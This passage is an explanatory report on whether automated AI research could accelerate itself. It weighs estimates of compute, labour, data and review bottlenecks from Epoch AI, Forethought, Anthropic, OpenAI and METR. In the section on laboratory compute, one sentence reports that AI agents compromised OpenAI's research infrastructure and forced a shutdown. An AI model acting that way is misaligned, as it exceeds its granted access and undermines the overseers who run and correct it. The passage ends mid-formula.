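- Human labour runs short if AI agents can do only some parts of research, for instance because they lack taste.
- Experiment compute runs short if new ideas need trial runs in proportion.
- Inference compute runs short if a laboratory has better AI researchers but cannot run enough copies of them.

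Data and training compute act mainly on E₃. A better algorithm may not produce a better system without more good data, although researchers disagree about how much past progress came from data. Training compute matters because, as Cunningham and colleagues read the evidence, many past improvements helped mostly in very large training runs. In the extreme case they describe, better algorithms don't help until the laboratory has enough chips to exploit them. But they note that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because the runs were getting larger, and that a laboratory with a fixed number of chips might look for different ones.

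The list has no order, since a shortage of any of the five can bring the loop below the threshold.

An experiment by METR provides some direct evidence on inference compute. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their gains levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. More spending on AI labour did not get the agents past this plateau, though the results came from a single run on one narrow task.

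### Fifteen per cent against nine

To quantify the loop, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged the condition into three factors whose product must exceed one: the return to research, how strongly research effort responds to AI capability, and how strongly capability responds to better algorithms. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score.

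The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency triples every year, according to a 2024 estimate. Staff at the leading laboratories and the world's stock of AI chips have also each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio is about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much better algorithms raise capability by fitting a line through the scores of existing models. Each tenfold increase in training compute goes with about 15 more points on the index, a slope of 6.5 in the model's units. They assume that better algorithms act exactly like more training compute, although the evidence on large runs counts against this.

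With the other factors set to 1 and 6.5, the remaining factor has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The threshold depends heavily on the first factor. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Cunningham and colleagues cite two other estimates for the whole training process, 3.5 times and 10 times a year. In the last row below, research effort is instead assumed to have been growing tenfold a year.

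| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 3 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 10 times | 32% |

Effort could well grow faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left inference compute out of the growth rate because they assumed its share of spending was still small.

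In the survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them roughly four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI tools. If the fourfold gain came over those 16 points, productivity rose by ln 4 / 16, or about 9% a point, compared with the threshold of 15%. To reach the threshold, the staff would have had to become nearly 12 times as productive over the same period.

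Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which over 16 points would be only 2% to 4% per point. Gains in worker productivity also overstate gains in research, because labour is only one input to research. This suggests that the loop has been further below the threshold than the 9% figure implies.

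However, the 9% is an average over a period in which AI help was growing. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the second half of those 16 points, the rate in that half would have been 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that research is probably becoming more responsive to capability and that the feedback loops appear to be strengthening. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, though it might last only until one of the five shortages stopped it. They think it is more likely to come first in the narrow skills that improve algorithms than across everything AI does.

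Two of the nine, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, were blunter in a note for METR. They called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

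## Forethought's case that compute binds late

Epoch AI expects a shortage of chips to stop the feedback loop in AI research soon after it starts. Researchers at Forethought think AI systems could make research many times faster on a fixed stock of chips, and that compute would become the binding constraint late or not at all. Their argument mostly concerns what happens once AI can do the whole research job, when people no longer slow down coding or the choice of experiments.

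### When software research feeds itself

A software intelligence explosion is an acceleration of AI progress that needs no additional chips. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) explains how one could start. AI systems that can do every research task find better software, so the same chips can run more of them, and they find further improvements. But they find the easy improvements first, and each advance takes more work than the last.

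In Forethought's example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half for the second. Progress slows although the workforce keeps doubling. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then about 1.1, and in the model software efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In reality, physical limits would stop the improvement earlier.

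Eth and Davidson express the balance as r, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, though software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. If r is 3 instead, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, and the fifth takes under five days.

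Researchers can estimate r from past growth rates, as Cunningham and colleagues did for the return to research, using the number of human researchers to measure effort. The best data come from image recognition, for which Epoch AI estimated 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates in other areas range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. These data leave out improvements made after a model's main training run and gains in what AI can do, so Eth and Davidson raised the estimate, giving a range of about 1 to 4.

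All these gains came while researchers' computing power was growing, so some of them may be due to the extra compute. To allow for this, Eth and Davidson cut the range to between 0.5 and 2. The size of the cut is a judgement, and the threshold of 1 is in the middle of the resulting range.

### Davidson's replies to the compute objection

Tom Davidson answers the objection at greater length in the Forethought note that the production formula above comes from. Economists' estimates of ρ range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap research at between 2 and 100 times its present speed. He gives several reasons to expect a value nearer zero for AI research, some much better than others.

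Most estimates of ρ measure what happens within a year or so when labour grows and machinery doesn't. Over decades, economies behave more as if ρ were zero. Davidson borrows Charles Jones's explanation that firms need time to invent methods that suit a new mix of inputs. AI researchers who think much faster than people might reorganise their work in days or weeks. But reorganising research is itself research, and if learning to do good work with little compute takes trial runs, the available compute limits how fast they can reorganise. Economies also kept adding machinery over those decades, whereas a software intelligence explosion has only the chips it starts with.

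Davidson also points out that the estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the manufacturing figure, but it doesn't show that the true figure is higher. The same problem affects Davidson's own projections, which extrapolate the same formula just as far.

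His next reply is that these studies measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar distinction, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students could plausibly do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. But the production formula treats a smarter researcher only as more labour. Skill can raise the ceiling only if it makes each experiment more valuable, as taste does in the AI Futures Model, so the reply is an argument for a different formula.

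A stronger reply is that better algorithms reduce the compute that research experiments need. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that only large experiments matter, such as those that use 1% of a laboratory's compute, and that better software doesn't increase their number. Davidson responds that algorithms have kept improving over the past ten years even though the world can now run fewer of these large experiments, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. Eth and Davidson add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

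That evidence is not conclusive. The number of researchers grew over the same ten years and may have made up for the missing experiments. Predicting how a known method will scale is also easier than learning whether a new one works at scale, and Cunningham and colleagues think many past improvements helped mostly in very large runs.

Davidson's last reply is that there may be several routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the compute limit. Laboratories could extrapolate from small experiments, design better experiments, or improve the software that lets a model use tools. But a route that needs little compute must also keep producing gains. Better tools for an existing model may soon stop helping if nobody trains a better model.

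### A range for ρ and what it implies

Davidson's range for ρ, between −0.2 and 0, comes mainly from a thought experiment. He asked how fast AI software would improve if a laboratory kept today's chips but had unlimited superintelligent researchers. After listing what these researchers could do and talking to people in the field, he found a ceiling below 10 times the present speed implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A ceiling of about 30 corresponds to ρ = −0.2. He acknowledges that a sceptic can accept a lower ceiling. The range therefore quantifies his view of the bottleneck but adds no independent evidence for it.

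He concludes that compute would matter little early in an explosion and a great deal once research labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula supports a weaker claim. The table shows the speed of research relative to today, with compute fixed and equal weights on compute and labour.

| Growth in research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 |
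| 1,000 times | 32 | 18 | 10 |
| 100,000 times | 316 | 66 | 20 |

With 1,000 times the labour, research goes only a third as fast if ρ is −0.2 as it would if ρ were zero. Forethought's modelling starts with nearly that much labour, because it defines full automation as 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, or 900 times the labour. If ρ is −0.2, compute would therefore slow research somewhat from the start of full automation.

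Davidson very tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10 to 40%. He defines this as software alone raising effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year. Effective training compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.

### Whether labour and compute are balanced today

Davidson's calculations give compute and labour equal weight, as if both were equally scarce today. Ryan Greenblatt objected that this is an assumption about where laboratories happen to stand. Suppose a company had a modern laboratory's chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks slowly. If Bob assumed that compute and labour were equally scarce for him and used a clearly negative ρ, he would calculate that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make research only a few times as fast, even though real laboratories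 with the same chips are already far faster than he is.

Greenblatt also tested the formula against history. He estimates that since 2012 the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and frontier labour by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should by now be so scarce that more chips would hardly help, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their budgets on compute. Instead, that share has grown. Davidson found this a persuasive argument against the simple formula, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2.

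He still defended the equal weights, because laboratories pay very high salaries to top researchers who keep asking for more compute, which suggests that both inputs are scarce. He also noted that the historical argument is weaker if the second input is large experiments rather than raw compute, because the number of large experiments has changed much less. Starting from balance, a tenfold rise in labour relative to large experiments would leave labour with an elasticity of 0.28 even at Epoch AI's ρ of −0.4. Compute would then be the tighter constraint, but more researchers would still help, which fits what laboratories report. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger if it is about large experiments rather than raw compute.

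Greenblatt doubts that the ceiling is as low as 10, but accepting his objection about starting points could raise or lower it. With ρ at −0.2, a lower weight for compute raises the ceiling sharply from 32, as shown earlier, but a weight of 0.7 lowers it to about 6.

### Three years of progress in one

In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Thomas Houlden simulated the explosion. The simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research, and compute stays fixed from then on. For each run, they drew the uncertain quantities at random from ranges and measured how much progress occurred within a short period.

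| Progress at recent rates | Chance it takes a year or less | Chance it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software improvement.

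The 60% depends heavily on the speed-up at the moment of automation, which Forethought places between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8. Fitting six years of software progress into one year takes an average speed of six times normal, and the chance of drawing an initial speed-up of at least 6 from that range is itself about 60%. The evidence for the range is thin. Two of the estimates behind it, 10 and 28, come from one survey of five researchers, and another, 21, comes from AI 2027's small poll about working with less compute. A simple economic model gave 15.

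Whether progress then accelerates depends on r. Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's image-recognition figure and adjusted it step by step.

| Step | r |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition data | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 |
| No growth in experiment compute | 3 |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 |
| Easier improvements used up by 2030 | 1.2 |

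Each adjustment involves a judgement, and the final r is close enough to 1 for any of them to matter. The doubling for more capable AI treats better researchers as equivalent to some number of extra copies, which is hard to reconcile with the point about Alec Radford. Without the doubling, r would end at about 0.6, and progress would slow after the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden also set ρ to zero, the end of Davidson's range most favourable to an explosion, and they flag this as an important assumption. In their economic model, 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast amount to about 231 times the labour, after a discount for overlapping work. That makes software progress 15 times as fast if ρ is zero, 7.5 times as fast if it is −0.2, and 4.3 times as fast at Epoch AI's value of −0.4.

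A shortage of compute reduces acceleration more than it reduces the initial speed. Forethought's model makes r proportional to labour's elasticity, which it holds at 0.5. With ρ at −0.2, the jump in labour would cut that elasticity to 0.25 and reduce r from 1.2 to 0.6. Undoing Forethought's earlier deduction for experiment compute would raise r only to about 0.8. So on Forethought's own figures, AI could make research several times faster while a shortage of compute prevented any further acceleration.

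Trammell's argument about dividing up research also bears on r. The conventional model, as Epoch AI explains it, infers the strength of the feedback loop from historical growth rates. Those rates come from a period when research teams grew gradually, and millions of researchers arriving at once might get in one another's way far more. Davidson and Houlden discount parallel work, but in their formula the discount affects only how quickly progress speeds up or slows down, not which of the two happens.

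The 20% chance of ten years' progress in one year also depends on software having a lot of room to improve. Davidson and Houlden guess that it could become 6 to 16 orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching its limits. They compared AI training with the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime, then estimated how far the brain falls short of the best possible learner. They call this estimate their most uncertain input. They also assume that nobody pauses to understand new developments, check their safety or assess legal risks, which rules out a review bottleneck.

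### Data

A shortage of data could also weaken the loop. A later Forethought note argues that it would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. By definition, better software gets the same ability from less compute and less data. A laboratory can also use the same data in many experiments, so the amount of data need not grow.

Improving the quality of data is harder. Companies now do this partly by paying experts to demonstrate what they know. Once AI systems surpass the experts, the systems will have to produce better examples than any that exist. New methods pose a similar problem. AI systems learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, but nothing comparable will exist for methods they invent themselves. Because they need far more examples than people do, they could be worse than people at using their own inventions.

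The note answers that these handicaps apply about equally to every step. Two successive steps in ability that would otherwise have taken four months and one month might take six months and six weeks, so the second would still be faster. The author would be surprised if data made the explosion take more than twice as long. The argument fails if it gets harder with each generation for AI to produce examples better than its own work. Making those examples also uses scarce compute, so solving the data problem would increase the demand for it.

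Forethought is less confident about the period before full automation. There is plenty of data on how to code but little that demonstrates good research taste, and Forethought accepts that this shortage could significantly delay the automation of research. In that case, data would bind before the explosion begins.

The note also concedes that some algorithms may work better only in larger training runs. If software progress would be half as fast without growth in training runs, r would halve, which "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". The author classes this as a compute bottleneck. Davidson and Houlden's cut from 3 to 1.7 accounts for much the same effect, so their median of 1.2 may already allow for it. If it doesn't, the median falls to 0.6.

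### Feedback from the rest of the economy

A software feedback loop that can't sustain itself alone might still keep going with help from other fields. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which discoveries and automation in one make research in the others more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if these two feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

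In their simulation, full automation of software research combined with 5% automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, meaning that growth in the model becomes infinite. That is much slower than the explosions Davidson and Houlden simulated, and it gives other industries time to contribute.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. That condition matters because, in Benjamin Jones's weak-link calculation, a delay in automating the last tasks would eliminate most of the potential gain. If those tasks include building data centres and making chips, compute remains the binding constraint until AI can do that work.

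## What the laboratories report: review, then direction, then compute

The forecasts above mostly estimate how far extra AI labour can push research if a laboratory's stock of chips stays fixed, but laboratories keep buying chips. Anthropic and OpenAI, which both published figures on their own automation in 2026, expect to run short of human attention before compute.

### Anthropic's order and its three futures

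In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic divides the building of a model into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which means deciding what to run, interpreting the results and picking what to try next. In engineering, it expects people to stop writing code once Claude's code is as good as theirs, and many of its staff thought Claude had roughly reached that level by mid-2026. People would then only review, and if they couldn't keep up with what Claude wrote, review would limit the pace. In research, Claude can already run a well-specified experiment as well as a skilled person, which leaves people to decide which experiments are worth running. The pace would depend entirely on compute, or on how fast AI systems found ways to need less of it, only if those systems learned to make these choices too.

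Anthropic also describes three possible futures, and each has a different limit on the pace of research.

| Future | What limits the pace | Anthropic's view |
|---|---|---|
| The trend stalls | Judgement that bigger training runs can't supply, or a shortage of chips, electricity or network capacity | Unlikely |
| Efficiency gains compound while people set directions and judge results | Human review and the capacity to pursue new ideas | Where the evidence points |
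| AI systems build their successors | Compute, and how fast AI finds efficiencies | Plausible if trends continue |

This order is not strict. Review becomes scarce because Claude writes code, and direction becomes scarce because Claude runs experiments, so a laboratory could be short of both in the same month. Compute is the only limit left in the third future, but in the first, a shortage of chips or power stops progress while people are still doing much of the research.

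Anthropic also gives two accounts of what happens if Claude never acquires good research taste. In the essay's first future, progress could stall until someone finds a new kind of model. Elsewhere, Anthropic argues that progress would keep accelerating, because most advances come from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and because large-scale progress depends mostly on the tools and resources that determine how many experiments a laboratory can run and how quickly. If that is right, compute belongs much earlier in the order.

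### Review and human attention

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into the company's production code. The company considers this figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and the remaining lines include files that no person wrote by hand. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

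Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. The fixes were useful, but they did not speed up development of the next model by four years.

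Anthropic reports that code review became a bottleneck as staff across the company pushed more code. The company now has Claude read proposed changes before they merge. Staff working with Claude also produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

People were still writing up to a fifth of the merged code at that point, so review became scarce before AI had fully taken over coding. The shortage may not have slowed research much, though, because Anthropic's review bottleneck affects code that joins a shared codebase, and researchers can often run trial scripts that no colleague has read. The surplus of ideas bears more directly on research. It is consistent with ideas running out last, but a laboratory with more ideas than it can pursue already needs good judgement to choose among them. Anthropic doesn't say whether people or chips limit how many it can pursue.

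In October 2026 Anthropic published a study of its own workforce that suggests people are a bottleneck. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, AI agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The share of interactive sessions spent setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026. iXBT's *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов* (2026), a Russian report on the same study, adds that in some teams reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half the working week. Staff named checking and coordination as growing limits.

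A waiting agent costs little, however, and a person may leave several sessions open on purpose, so the 80% does not mean four-fifths of the possible work went undone. Anthropic also grew quickly while it adopted agents and had no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effects of growth from those of agents.

Anthropic gave newer figures for code in its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October for a stock-market listing. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September, and that the average volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

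The jump from 8 to 45 in one quarter is hard to interpret because the earlier figure is for the typical engineer and the later one is an average, which a few very heavy users can pull up. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus does not define "contribution" or give the share of generated code that reaches production without human changes.

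### Direction

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 that would set its own research questions and need less supervision (Fortune, 2026). In Anthropic's terms, the intern does the experiments, and the researcher would also take over direction.

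The intern still needs a lot of steering. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Agents therefore often needed help with work much shorter than the multi-day tasks in the definition.

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by stage of research, using a classification that Epoch AI developed. Every category grew between January and August 2026. Agents did much more monitoring of runs and gave much more technical help. Debugging became easier for researchers, and attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for those with faulty experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal share of the agents' output, and researchers still chose the direction themselves.

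By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Anthropic measured the division of work differently, with an R&D Automation Index that uses Epoch AI's scale from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where AI completes it without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above,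 and none was at AL5.

At least 64% of the work was therefore at AL3, where people still direct the work closely. The index can also jump when AI improves only a little, because many tasks may be just below the threshold for AL4. The rise from under 1% to 26% doesn't necessarily mean that Claude became 26 times as useful for research in six months.

### Compute

OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It describes compute as another limit that may matter more as the others ease. This order matches Anthropic's, but OpenAI's records suggest chips were already scarce in 2026.

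On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra-class models to more secure environments after early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the chips allocated to those models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results.) The allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up about 85% of the loss. Researchers evidently had other uses for the chips, because many would have stood idle if they had been short of ideas or of time to set up runs. Those uses may have been much less valuable, since a laboratory tends to give chips to its best projects first. Allocation figures also don't show what anyone learned from the runs.

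OpenAI's experiment counts are harder to interpret. In August, experiments per active experimenter reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, alongside wider use of coding agents. OpenAI's compute also grew significantly over the period, so the extra experiments could have come from faster coding, more chips or both.

Safety controls also held research back that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training. Reinforcement-learning training fell sharply while teams adapted to the new restrictions. Neither company's order of bottlenecks includes such a limit, which depends on how much risk a company accepts rather than its supply of labour or chips.

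Anthropic told investors in November 2026 about its last stage, in which compute and efficiency set the pace. Willison (2026), a software developer who transcribed parts of the presentation, quotes an account of "compute multipliers", which are discoveries that let the same chips train better models. Anthropic expects Claude to find them entirely by itself, so that they accumulate faster and faster. It also says Claude took three days to get itself running on AMD chips, whereas supporting a new kind of chip used to take dozens of engineers months.

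This is close to Davidson's argument that better algorithms loosen the compute limit, and Epoch AI's objection about experiments applies to it too. The presentation was also meant to sell shares.

### How far to trust the companies' figures

Nearly all these numbers come from the companies they describe. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, found that public evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) similarly complained that OpenAI had chosen the target for the intern, written the definition and done the grading.

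The companies' own models also did much of the grading. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, grouped them into 542 categories and had Claude research how staff carried them out. A separate Claude then rated the level of automation. Claude also judged success on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks, for which the company reported a 76% success rate in May 2026, up 50 points in six months.

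OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. A classifier that resembles the model doing the work may miss the same mistakes. The omitted tasks are probably among the hardest to check, so OpenAI's success rates may look highest on the tasks that need review least.

The two companies' measures also can't be combined. A task that Claude "leads" still has a human supervisor, who may step in, so Anthropic could count it as led by AI while OpenAI would record an intervention. Staff surveys don't settle the matter. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's staff reported was the median answer from 130 people in March 2026, and the company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence because of its small sample,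 coarse questions and framing.

### An outside assessment

The best independent check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), written after 11 weeks of work with the company's internal data and staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate, that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers.

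The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Even so, the volume of code grew far more than the pace of research. If 45 times as much code meant coding 45 times as fast, and nothing else had sped up, Amdahl's law would imply that coding had taken up just under half of the research cycle. Even instant coding would then raise the pace only from 1.9 times its original level to about 1.94 times. Both assumptions are doubtful, because more code doesn't necessarily mean faster coding and AI helps with other steps too. But the calculation shows how a company could produce many times more code and only about double its pace.

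METR nonetheless saw no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR has little confidence in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. Slow review is compatible with the finding because it can reduce the gain from AI without stopping progress.

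Outsiders can't check it either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, argued in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk showing other developers how to go faster. He said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

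## How far research labour can replace experiment compute

METR found no compute shortage that would stop Anthropic's progress within a year. Anthropic keeps adding chips, though, so the finding does not show how far AI labour could advance research on a fixed supply. The forecasts first disagree on this question. With Epoch AI's substitution parameter of −0.4, research can go at most about six times as fast as at the start, while Davidson's range allows 32 times or no limit. Neither figure is based on data from AI research. Epoch AI took its parameter from American factories, Davidson used a thought experiment, and AI 2027 used small polls about having a tenth of the compute.

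### Estimates from what laboratories buy

Whitfill and Wu made a first attempt to estimate the parameter from the behaviour of AI companies, using 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each observation covers one company in one year.

Their method relies on prices. Suppose a company wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, the company will use more compute per employee, and it will switch further if compute is a good replacement for people. Whitfill and Wu therefore fitted a line through the data:

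ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope σ is the elasticity of substitution, and ρ = 1 − 1/σ as before. Fixed compute puts a ceiling on research if σ is below 1, but not if σ is above 1.

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute is 2.58, meaning that when wages rose 1% relative to the price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.6, well above even Davidson's range.

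Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ a second way, because a company that trains bigger models probably needs bigger experiments. They divided each company's research compute by the compute in its training runs, which gives the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run. The new estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour cannot replace experiments at all, and a company that hired more researchers without running more large experiments would gain nothing.

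The two versions give different results because they use prices that moved in opposite directions relative to wages. A unit of compute became much cheaper, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as buyers do when a cheaper input can substitute for a more expensive one. A frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. On that measure, the growing share of spending looks like companies paying more for something they can't do without.

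Each version has a serious weakness. If raw compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, but it reversed it. The second version needs a figure for research compute, and Whitfill and Wu had data only on training compute. They assumed that research compute was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments is therefore constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio changed. Their headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of their wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

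Whitfill and Wu's two estimates still disagree in most of their checks. For DeepMind alone, which has the best wage data, the estimates are 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of this check as qualitatively similar, although an estimate below 1 implies a ceiling and 2.58 does not. An estimate of 0.89 implies a ρ of −0.12, inside Davidson's range, and a ceiling of about 325 times the starting pace if compute and labour have equal weights. The margin of error also includes values that imply no ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

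How far research labour can replace experiment compute depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. A laboratory that can learn what it needs from runs a thousandth of the size can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. Whitfill and Wu treat the skill of learning from small runs as fixed. If AI researchers were better at it than people, they could run more useful experiments without more chips, which would raise the limit that compute places on research progress.

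### Algorithms that pay off mainly in large runs

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to doubt that small experiments are enough. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the pretraining of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gain came from, they took a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, removed its newer components one at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Together, the changes they tested, including the transformer itself, made training only 7.9 times more efficient at this small scale. Adding published estimates for other improvements raised the total to about 76 times.

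Scale accounts for most of the remaining gap. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage was 7.9 times for an easy target score and 29 times for a harder one that took more compute. Extrapolated to 2023 training runs, the advantage was 352 times. A better rule for balancing model size against training data added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. Together, the transformer and this rule make up 88% of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, measured in logarithms.

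The history of the second change shows how small runs can mislead. Researchers at OpenAI published an earlier rule in 2020, and later work found that it was wrong partly because they had derived it from models that were too small. Extrapolation from small models can work, and Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's successful prediction of GPT-4's properties. But Gundlach and colleagues warn that an algorithm may look unimpressive or even harmful in a small test and still be valuable in a large one. A laboratory short of chips might therefore discard a useful algorithm.

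The study's result is also an extrapolation from models far smaller than those of 2023. The two changes still account for most of the gains if the estimated difference in scaling is off by 25% either way, but more careful tuning might have made the LSTMs scale better. The study stops at 2023, so it misses most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

Cunningham and colleagues use a formula to show what such algorithms could do to an automated laboratory. The usual assumption is that capability C is algorithmic efficiency A times training compute T, so that doubling either one doubles capability. Their extreme alternative is

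C = min(A, T) · T

where min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. The table uses invented units.

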